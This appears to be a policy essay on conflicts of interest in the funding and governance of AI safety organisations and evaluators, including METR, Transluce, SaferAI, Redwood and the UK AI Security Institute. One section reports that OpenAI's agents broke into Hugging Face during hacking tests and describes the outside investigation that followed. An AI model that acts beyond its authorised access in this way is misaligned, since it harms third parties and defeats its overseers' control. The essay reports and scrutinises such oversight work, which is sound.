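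*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared similarly accomplished life scientists funded on different terms. Some had long grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people and tolerates early failure. The others relied mainly on shorter, more closely defined government grants. The Hughes scientists produced about 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also published more failures, judged by how little other scientists cited them, and were more likely to explore new lines of work. The researchers matched the two groups carefully but could not assign the grants at random, so some of the difference may come from whom the institute chose.

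These findings apply unevenly to AI safety. The industry studies are most relevant to evaluators that sell services to AI companies, and much less relevant to a foundation with nothing to sell. Scientists take a lot of money to redirect, but a small AI safety nonprofit would probably take less. A biologist may have spent ten years building a laboratory around one organism, whereas a team that tests AI models can often switch to a different danger within weeks, as in the earlier invented example. The nonprofit may also have fewer funders to choose from. The evidence on long grants applies best, since it concerns how people plan when they expect to be judged soon, though AI safety organisations are seldom as well established as the scientists in the study.

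### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

A board seat should let a funder influence research between grants. Open Philanthropy tried this in 2017, when it recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years and its own executive director, Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement in response. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, not on what the money would buy.

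Karnofsky was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. About a year later, OpenAI listed Karnofsky, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman as its four directors. Karnofsky therefore had a quarter of the votes and far more contact with the staff than most non-executive directors have.

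The seat's effect is much less clear. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had discussed it with Karnofsky, wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter was unsure how much anyone could legally disclose and thought it hard to prove that any one director had changed a board's decision. That is fair, but it gives outsiders nothing they can check. Karnofsky was still a director in 2019, when OpenAI created its commercial arm, and there seems to be no public record of whether he altered the terms.

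Open Philanthropy planned to check in its follow-up whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences" in OpenAI's activities. It would decide on renewal mainly by whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether the partnership was tangibly helping it become one. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its answers. Karnofsky said in a later interview, quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, that the board seat was meant to let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance for a few years at a crucial early stage. His remark is little evidence of what the seat achieved. He left the board in 2021, two years before it dismissed Altman.

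Critics thought that OpenAI had gained more than Open Philanthropy. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Because OpenAI already had wealthy backers, he argued that it wanted the funder's endorsement more than its cash, and that the two organisations were validating each other. However, the commenter who had spoken to Karnofsky recalled that Altman would have been happy to have Open Philanthropy join but did not press it. If so, OpenAI could probably have managed without the money, and Open Philanthropy had little leverage over it. The commenter also thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have needed to raise its next round sooner or would have received more from its original backers.

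The seat therefore gave Open Philanthropy authority and information, but no decision is publicly known to have changed because of it. If an organisation got 60% of its income from a nominee's employer, though, other directors might defer to the nominee on research even when the funder had no view, and the minutes would record only that everyone agreed.

### Trustees with two roles at Effective Ventures

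Effective Ventures, GovAI's former sponsor, had a less deliberate connection to one of its funders. One Effective Ventures trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, a philanthropic organisation attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Another was an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, which the foundation had created. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Charity Commission opened its inquiry on 19 December and announced it in January.

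The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that it was unclear whether the two were acting for Effective Ventures or for the FTX Foundation at any given time. Effective Ventures had rules about conflicts of interest in its governing document, but it had not trained trustees or staff to recognise or report them. Until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, it did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts when they joined.

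The Commission did not find that the trustees had abused their positions. It saw no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. The other trustees excluded the two trustees from decisions about the bankruptcy, set the FTX money aside and took legal advice. The charity later returned about $4.2 million under a settlement, and both trustees resigned during the inquiry. The Commission said in its press statement that it was satisfied the trustees had moved quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve conflicts.

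These findings mostly concern money and procedure. The inquiry did not examine whether the two trustees had steered Effective Ventures' projects towards work the Future Fund liked, and it had no particular reason to. They could have done so without breaking any rule, perhaps without noticing, since someone who helps to run a funder knows which proposals it would welcome. A declaration of interests would have shown the other trustees whose advice to treat with care, but not what a fully independent trustee would have advised.

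FTX's collapse also shows that a notice period gives limited protection. A funder that has promised twelve months' warning cannot keep that promise if it goes bankrupt, and its creditors may want back the money it has already paid.

### The government's letter to the Alan Turing Institute

In both earlier cases the funder's influence on research is hard to trace, but the British government put its wishes to the Alan Turing Institute in a letter. The Turing is the national institute for AI and data science, not an AI safety organisation. It is formally an independent charity but depends on public money, including a five-year grant of £100 million that it secured in 2024.

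In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, the chair of the Alan Turing Institute. Kyle wanted the institute to focus on defence, national security and Britain's own AI capabilities, and to reorient its other work to support them. He accepted that the institute was independent, but argued that because it relied on public money, it was imperative to get good value, according to Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*. He also asked for changes to the executive team so that its members had the right background for the new work.

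BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* quotes Kyle as saying the institute should continue to receive the funding it needed for its reforms, but that the government could review its longer-term funding the following year. Staff took this as a threat. In August some of them complained to the Charity Commission, warning that the institute might collapse. BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reports that Gurr said the Turing would "step up". Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced on 4 September that she was leaving.

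The board commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former air force commodore, to advise on how the institute could support the government's ambitions in defence and intelligence. It also adopted a new mission to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyber attacks. By then the institute had closed, completed or transferred 78 projects that did not fit its new direction, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*.

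The institute had begun cutting months before the minister's letter, so the letter should not be credited with all 78 cuts. Innes had announced a narrower agenda in March, and in April the chief scientist had said the institute would keep only 22 of 104 projects, which implies ending 82. In late 2024, 93 staff had signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership. The staff unrest continued after the minister's letter, and Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports that employees wanted the whole leadership replaced. Innes's departure therefore had more than one likely cause.

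Kyle's letter probably had its greatest effect on the purpose of the institute's remaining work. The institute's own strategy had covered health and the environment as well as defence, but the government wanted defence and security at the centre. Kyle lost the technology post in the September reshuffle, but later that month a minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that the government was still working to deliver Kyle's vision, as Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records.

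In 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds the Alan Turing Institute, published the results of an independent review. The reviewers recognised the institute's scientific excellence, as one of UKRI's research councils had done after an earlier review (EPSRC, 2024), but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory" (UKRI, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*). They recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. They also wanted stakeholders represented on the board and the return of external scientific advice, which suggests that the institute had gone through much of this change without such advice.

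The incoming chief executive had until September to produce a plan, which independent assessors would then examine. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" towards better value for taxpayers. The institute survived and moved towards the work its funder wanted. A review of value for money can only partly show whether that work is more useful to the public than the health and environmental research the institute might otherwise have done.

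The funder got much of what it wanted without holding a board seat or withdrawing any money. The board kept all its legal powers and could have rejected the letter and looked for other funding, but replacing a £100 million grant would have been very difficult. The trustees also had good reasons of their own to want a narrower portfolio.

### Whether funders investigate more thoroughly than boards

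Karnofsky considers the board the only reliable check on a nonprofit's chief executive. One reply is that large funders often investigate small organisations more thoroughly than the directors do. A foundation's staff can spend weeks on an application, compare the applicant with similar organisations and ask experts for private opinions, which is more than most directors who meet quarterly would do. Before its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy visited the office, spoke to the leaders and consulted other AI companies, safety organisations and its own technical advisers.

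Not every funder investigates applicants closely. Zvi helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside "recommenders" to assess applications. In 2024 and 2025 he worked well beyond the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. Small donors may do even less if they assume that the main funder has already checked. An organisation with ten funders may then have been seriously investigated by only one of them, or by none if each relied on another.

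The claim is therefore most convincing for a large grant to a small organisation, when the sum justifies weeks of investigation. A foundation making a $28 million grant can afford to pay someone to read every research plan, but the same work might cost a sizeable part of a $150,000 grant.

But an investigation is useful as oversight only if the investigator looks for the right thing and can act on what they find. A foundation's staff answer to its own board and donors, so they may check carefully whether a nonprofit is carrying out the foundation's strategy and never ask whether that strategy suits the nonprofit's mission. Manheim's funders give him a lot of freedom by paying for broad themes, but that is their choice, and a funder with narrower priorities could call the same freedom drift. The nonprofit's own directors owe loyalty to it and at least have a duty to ask what it needs.

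The usual objection that funders can act only by leaving is slightly too strong, because the Turing's funder had a great deal of influence by raising the possibility of leaving. A funder can also delay a payment, offer extra money for a change or ask awkward questions at renewal. These methods all work best on an organisation that cannot replace the money, whether or not the funder is right. A board can correct one decision without disturbing the rest of the organisation, and can do so at any time if it knows what is going on.

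In the invented example, someone at the first funder may well understand the evaluator's research better than any director does. Suppose that person discovers in the fourth month of a three-year grant that the evaluator has stopped publishing unwelcome results. If the grant agreement doesn't cover publication, the funder may have to wait more than two years to use its main power. The directors could deal with the problem at their next meeting, but only if someone told them about it.

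## Checking ties between funders and the companies being evaluated

A funder may also have a personal financial interest in what an evaluator finds. Suppose an engineer at an AI company gives an evaluator $100,000, and most of her savings are in the company's shares. If the evaluator reports that the company's newest model is dangerous, the company may delay the release and its shares may fall, leaving her with less to give next year. She may influence the evaluator without asking for anything, because its director knows where she works and can work out that a critical report might reduce her next donation.

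*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) mentions sources of this conflict other than donations: regular contracts with a single company, shares that an evaluator's staff own, and the hope of a later job at the company. Shares are a particular problem because evaluators recruit from AI companies, whose employees usually have to wait before they can sell their stock.

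In late September 2026, the companies that signed a voluntary safety document at the White House pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". But according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess.

### Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, according to noze's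 *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The three investigators from METR and Redwood worked as one team, and METR now lists Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist at the time, among its technical staff. Their report is therefore best counted as one outside opinion, although *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes METR and Redwood as two independent research firms.

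Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Coefficient's closest ties are to Anthropic, not OpenAI. Coefficient's main funder is the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whom Anthropic named as an investor in its $124 million funding round in May 2021. Coefficient co-founder Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025.

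If this money biased Redwood, it could have done so in either direction. A report that embarrassed OpenAI might help Anthropic, its competitor, but a frightening report might damage confidence in every AI company, including Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had directly influenced Coefficient's grants. It adds that no mechanism exists to prevent this, though that is hard for an outsider to know.

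OpenAI's control over the investigation is a more immediate concern than Coefficient's money. OpenAI chose the investigators, gave them access on its own premises and could redact what they published. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the published text, but they could vouch only for what they saw in six days.

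#### Berger's estimate of giving from AI wealth

Ties of this kind are likely to multiply. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan reports that this is a modelled projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic listed in November.

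The estimate covers all causes, so most of the money would probably go to health, education and other causes unrelated to AI. But if 1% went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, more than six times what Longview directed in 2025. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of their valuations, meaning that the budgets for this scrutiny will rise and fall with the companies' share prices.

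That goes a little too far for now, since evaluators still receive money from governments and older fortunes, but it describes the incentive well. A donor who has moved shares into a charity no longer gains personally when the price rises, but the charity has more to give away. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients, and any evaluator that hopes to receive some of it has a reason to want the company to prosper.

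### Jaan Tallinn, SaferAI and Anthropic

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates twelve AI companies on how well they manage risk, using 65 criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear power. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI's primary funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who is also an observer on Anthropic's board. Anthropic's announcement of its 2021 funding round confirms that Tallinn led it. The claim that he is a board observer comes only from the newsletter, and readers can check Anthropic's prospectus to see whether he kept the seat after the listing.

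According to the newsletter, an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on its rating method, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The researcher may well have improved the method. Even so, Anthropic could influence the ratings through both the adviser and the funder, and readers would not learn of either connection from the scores.

Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. (The newsletter counts three downgrades, but these figures show two.) The downgrades are weak evidence against favouritism, because a company can tolerate a lower score as long as it stays ahead of its competitors and can show that ranking to customers and regulators.

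A better test would compare SaferAI's ranking with one by a rater that has no connection to Anthropic's investors. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also put Anthropic first in 2025, but Tallinn co-founded that institute, so the agreement between the two rankings does not show that either is independent. They may agree because Anthropic manages risk better than the others, which is quite plausible.

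### METR's ban and Transluce's disclosures

METR refuses some of the money from donors like these, while Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that evaluates AI systems, accepts such money and reports how much it received. The table compares what METR tells its donors and readers with Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

| | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | Has accepted none | May accept it, including as payment for evaluations. Received none directly in 2025 |
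| Gifts from current employees of AI companies | Refuses them, including gifts made at an employee's direction | Accepts them and publishes their share of its revenue |
| Gifts from former employees or investors who hold shares | No bar in its notice to donors | Accepts them and need not include them in that share |
| Free use of models or computing | Uses "significant free tokens" | May accept it, and discloses it in the research that uses it |
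| Funders' control over the work | Gifts through its recommended platform arrive unrestricted | Accepts no money that gives editorial control or forbids an area of research |
| Staff with conflicts | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports | Recuses anyone who works for the company or has a significant financial interest in it |

METR was once less strict about donations from individual employees of AI companies. In an earlier fundraising post, *FYI*, it said it was open to them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It also said money was tight because, to understand the companies' safety arguments, it needs researchers whom those companies would otherwise hire, at salaries that were rising very fast. METR therefore gave up money it could have put to good use, and the ban will cost it more if Berger's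 estimate is roughly right.

Despite the ban, METR still depends on the companies for free tokens and early access to their models. METR states in *Featured Research* that it takes no compensation for assessing risks. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models, so free tokens are in effect a discount. METR calls them significant but does not give their value where it lists its donors. If a company withdrew its tokens, METR would have to pay for them or run fewer tests, and it could not test an unreleased model without early access.

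Transluce reports that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all in unrestricted donations. Few organisations in the field disclose this much. The 32% would be more informative if readers knew how many donors it came from, because thirty donors would be less likely than one to withdraw the whole amount at once. But thirty donors would still share an employer and hold the same shares, so a fall in Anthropic's share price could reduce all their gifts together.

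Transluce treats the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer, so OpenAI could not avoid the disclosure rules by giving through its nonprofit. Transluce owns no shares in AI developers. When it publishes findings about a system, it discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either. The clause on competitors would have been useful in the Redwood case, where the donor's ties were to a company that nobody was investigating.

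Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes almost the opposite view of payment. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks companies to pay the market rate for evaluations, but refuses work if the fee depends on the result. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and recuses staff with a financial interest in them. A fixed fee at least makes clear what the company is buying. But the evaluator may still be lenient in order to win the next contract, as Arthur Andersen was with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited and which also paid it millions in consulting fees.

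### A $500,000 gift from an Anthropic employee

If an engineer at Anthropic offered METR $500,000, METR would have to refuse. It would also have to refuse money from her donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants), because the gift would still come at her direction.

An evaluator with Transluce's rules could take the money. Suppose it receives $10 million a year, including $3.2 million from Anthropic employees, the same 32% share as Transluce. Her $500,000 gift would raise the total to $10.5 million and the employees' part to $3.7 million, so the evaluator would publish a share of 35.2%. If it then tested an Anthropic model, it would disclose next to the results that it had received money from Anthropic employees.

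Now suppose she resigned last month and kept all her shares. METR's notice to donors refers to employees of AI companies, so under that wording METR could accept the gift. Transluce's policy defines a "developer employee" as someone employed by an AI developer when they gave the money, so her gift would count towards total revenue but not towards the part from developer employees. The evaluator would publish a figure of 30.5% ($3.2 million out of $10.5 million).

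| | METR | Evaluator with Transluce's rules |
|---|---|---|
| She still works at Anthropic | Refuses the gift | Accepts it; published share rises from 32% to 35.2% |
| She has left and kept her shares | Could accept it | Accepts it; published share falls from 32% to 30.5% |

In the second case, Transluce has taken another $500,000 from someone whose wealth depends on Anthropic, and its published figure has improved. The improvement comes from how the figure is defined, and there is no sign that Transluce intended it. Transluce could still mention the donor's shares when it publishes an evaluation, because its promise to disclose relevant conflicts is broader than the examples it gives.

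It is reasonable to measure employment, because a company can put pressure on an employee through her manager, her salary and her chances of promotion. A former employee no longer faces that pressure, and some people leave AI companies because they think the work is dangerous, so she may want a harsher report than anyone. But if the worry is that donors gain when the company does well, whether a donor holds shares matters more than whether she works there. A new employee who has not yet received any stock may have much less to lose from a bad evaluation than a former employee who still holds shares.

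Transluce already uses a better test for its own staff. It recuses anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including an interest held through a spouse or dependant, even if they have never worked there. If it asked large donors about such interests, it would identify both the former engineer and Tallinn.

METR's rule similarly leaves out investors. One of its supporters is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR acknowledges on its website, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as one of that fund's backers. METR can therefore truthfully say that it takes no donations from Anthropic's employees, even though some of its money may come from a man who led an investment in the company. METR has so many donors that it could probably lose his money without much trouble, but a reader who has heard only about the ban would not expect the connection.

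### Steering without editorial control

Transluce's first clause bars funders from rewriting its reports and excludes money that comes with a ban on studying something. A donor could not, for example, fund research on hacking on condition that Transluce not study a company's internal safety practices.

A donor can get much the same result by choosing whom to fund. Suppose an investor in an AI company receives proposals from two evaluators, one to test whether criminals could use AI models to attack hospitals and the other to check whether AI companies have kept their published safety promises. The investor sincerely thinks the first is more urgent, funds it for three years and declines the second, which never starts. The public gets a dozen honest reports on criminal use of AI, but none on whether companies kept their promises. The investor never saw a draft, and every report would pass an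 inspection for conflicts of interest.

Unrestricted gifts help only a little. METR's *Why donate?* recommends a platform that sends these gifts to METR in batches, but each donor has still chosen METR over other organisations, probably because of what it already studies.

Coefficient, the largest funder, increasingly decides which organisations exist. In a May 2026 job advertisement quoted in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it described a move towards "strategy-driven creation of new grantees", which means finding gaps in the field and recruiting people to start organisations that fill them. One new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year. After Coefficient declined a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation, its founder wrote that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them."

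He is a disappointed applicant, and Coefficient may have been right to turn him down, particularly as AI companies later released features similar to his tools. Any funder has to leave most questions unfunded, whatever shares its donors own. Steering funding becomes a conflict of interest only if the donor's financial interest affects what gets funded, and the donor may not know whether it did.

### The AI Evaluator Forum and its critic

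The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has begun to set common rules for evaluators with a standard called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the standard as covering independence, access and transparency. According to Transluce's summary, Requirement 2.3 is that evaluators publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations.

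The requirement is modest, because an evaluator must have a policy but can largely decide what it says. METR's ban on employees' gifts and Transluce's acceptance of them could both meet it. Meeting it would still be an improvement for an organisation like SaferAI, if the newsletter is right that SaferAI has published no policy.

The forum's members also wrote the standard that applies to them. METR's staff contributed to it. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, chairs the forum, and Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* invited people to the launch where the forum planned to release the standard. Industries often write their first standards this way because few other people understand the work. Outsiders may soon have more say, since the EU's AI Office asked experts in June 2026 what independence requirements it should set for external evaluators, according to the European Commission's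 *Call for participants* (2026).

In November 2026 the forum published an open letter about "embedded evaluators", who would work inside AI companies much as resident inspectors work inside nuclear power stations. One of its conditions was that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) responded in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's own members do not meet this condition.

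Joe Bak-Coleman mapped the connections between AI companies, evaluators and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another member organisation, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for Longview. Bak-Coleman says billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

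Bak-Coleman's examples are not equally serious. Dattani's two roles link one evaluator to another, so they may make METR and Transluce less likely to criticise each other, but they don't give him a reason to favour an AI company. Hedley did work for OpenAI, and would have such a reason if he still owns shares or hopes to go back. Drawing both as lines on a map makes the field look more uniformly compromised than it may be. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build the map, and asks readers to report errors.

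Bak-Coleman also borrows a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. METR tells staff to imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". The passage he quotes covers staff who work on a risk assessment, but he applies the test to funders and the whole field. METR might object, but it would have trouble explaining why a reasonable outsider should care about an employee's shares but not a major donor's.

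Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former employees of AI companies have sold their shares or changed their minds. He considers this beside the point because his criticism is of the structure and how it looks to the public. He is right that even an honest inspector is of little use if nobody trusts them. But the replies are relevant to whether an evaluation is biased. An evaluator whose staff have sold their shares has one less reason to be lenient, and a critic who ignores such sales gives evaluators no reason to make them.

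A stronger reply is that evaluators need people who understand how companies build AI models, and most of those people have worked at or close to an AI company. If the rules excluded all of them, companies could easily mislead their inspectors. This argument justifies hiring former employees, but it is a much weaker reason to take their former colleagues' money, since money is equally useful whoever gives it.

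The bias might also differ from the one the oil comparison suggests. Many of these donors give because they believe advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people, a claim Bak-Coleman regards as crankish, so they are unlikely to want an evaluator to declare everything safe. If their beliefs influence the work, evaluators may spend too much effort on AI systems escaping human control and too little on fraud, discrimination or harm to children. An evaluator could have this bias in its research agenda and still be very harsh on AI companies.

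### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, though it had promised orally not to train its models on them.

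Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's higher score was false, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different version of the model. But it suggests that Epoch was willing to publish a result its funder would not have liked. Epoch's mistake was disclosing the funding late. When o3's score was in the news, most people thought FrontierMath was an independent test, and they learned about the funding only after they had formed an opinion.

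A yearly statement of revenue would have come too late to prevent this, because the benchmark and the headline both appeared before the year ended. Disclosing relevant funding next to each result, as Transluce does, would have worked better, as long as Epoch had refused to sign a contract that forbade it.

### What evidence of bias would look like

These cases all contain evidence of ties, but none contains good evidence that a tie changed a finding. Such evidence exists in medicine. A Cochrane review of drug and device studies, which Bak-Coleman links to, found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The reviewers could show this because many researchers, with and without company money, had tested similar treatments. Koivula and Tlaie point to research on financial auditors, who also favour management when they stand to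 gain from it.

These results are a good reason for suspicion, but they do not show how large the effect is in AI evaluation. Researchers could measure it by having a tied and an untied evaluator test the same model without seeing each other's work, or by checking whether an evaluator treats its donors' company more gently than that company's competitors. An untied evaluator would be hard to find because there are so few evaluators and they share so many donors.

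Until then, readers have to judge from single cases. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that the evidence Anthropic presented was inadequate to show this, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to add the criticism. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic got the conclusion it wanted, and that a complaint about evidence harms a company much less than a finding that its model is dangerous.

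Findings that are never published are even harder to judge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. The companies have legitimate secrets, and METR explained the procedure openly. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses such information. A company can ask METR to leave out a damaging detail, and refusing the company's money doesn't give METR the power to include it anyway.

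## Overseeing government AI safety institutes

A government AI safety institute runs mainly on public money, so its director has less reason than METR's or SaferAI's to worry about donors' investments in AI companies. But the government that funds it also owns it, so ministers can change its leaders, budget and research agenda without persuading a board. AI companies may still decide which of their models it can access.

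### Who runs Britain's AI Security Institute

Until July 2026 the AI Security Institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham then became prime minister, broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specified that the institute was in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that includes Downing Street. On 30 November the institute's directors published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on a web page that still listed the institute under the abolished department.

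Burnham could move the institute without a vote in Parliament because no Act had created it. An earlier government set it up in November 2023 by turning the Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent institute through a policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). According to the paper, the institute would not be a regulator or take responsibility for companies' decisions to release models, and it would depend on companies to give it access.

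Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, has chaired the institute since it was a taskforce. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) describes him as a direct appointee of the secretary of state, who could therefore choose him without the open competition usual for public appointments. The institute seems to have no governing board, so his title gives him much less power than a charity's chair has.

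In July, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave if governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, also called the break-up of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) a mistake. She argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the department had only just recovered from the upheaval of its own creation. The government went ahead anyway. Hogarth could criticise the decision in public, which many officials cannot do, but he could not block it.

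The director runs the institute from day to day. Henry de Zoete took the job in August 2026, according to *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (UKTN, 2026). He had helped set up the institute, and had earlier been a ministerial adviser and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). Officials normally select civil servants on merit, but UKTN's report does not specify who chose de Zoete. Sovereign AI, another government body, which invests public money in British AI companies, was more open when it hired a managing partner that month. It published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (Sovereign AI, 2026), which states that ministers played no part in choosing Ashman.

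Jade Leung became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute in the autumn. She had been the institute's chief technology officer and, since August 2025, the prime minister's adviser on AI, reporting directly to him and the secretary of state. She is now also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Few people could understand the institute's research better, but if a vice-chair's job includes questioning that research, she will often be questioning a programme she helped to build.

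The institute's budget of £66 million a year is conditional. In the founding paper, the government promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding for the rest of the decade only if the institute could demonstrate that it still needed that much public money. Ministers would presumably judge whether it had. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* nevertheless describes British funding as secured until 2030.

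The institute also has the same superiors as people whose job is to promote AI. In the old department, one director general oversaw both ["AI opportunities" and the institute](*Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*). The new AI Taskforce, which now sits in the same office as the institute, exists mainly to spread AI through public services and increase economic growth.

### The advisory board and the conflicts alleged in 2023

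The founding paper mentions the advisory board in only one sentence, which states that the External Advisory Board of the Frontier AI Taskforce "will now advise" the institute. There seem to be no published terms of reference, minutes or record of advice, so an outsider cannot tell how often the board meets or whether the institute has to consult it. The institute's website names only one member, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

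The taskforce announced the original members in September 2023. According to BusinessCloud, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and the prime minister's representative for that year's AI Safety Summit, was vice-chair, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, was a member. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* also lists Christiano, who then ran a research nonprofit, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor who had led two medical bodies. Bengio and Christiano could judge technical research well. Collins knew about security threats, but as a serving official he was hardly independent of the government.

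The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit, soon alleged that several people at the taskforce had conflicts of interest. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* sets out its claims:

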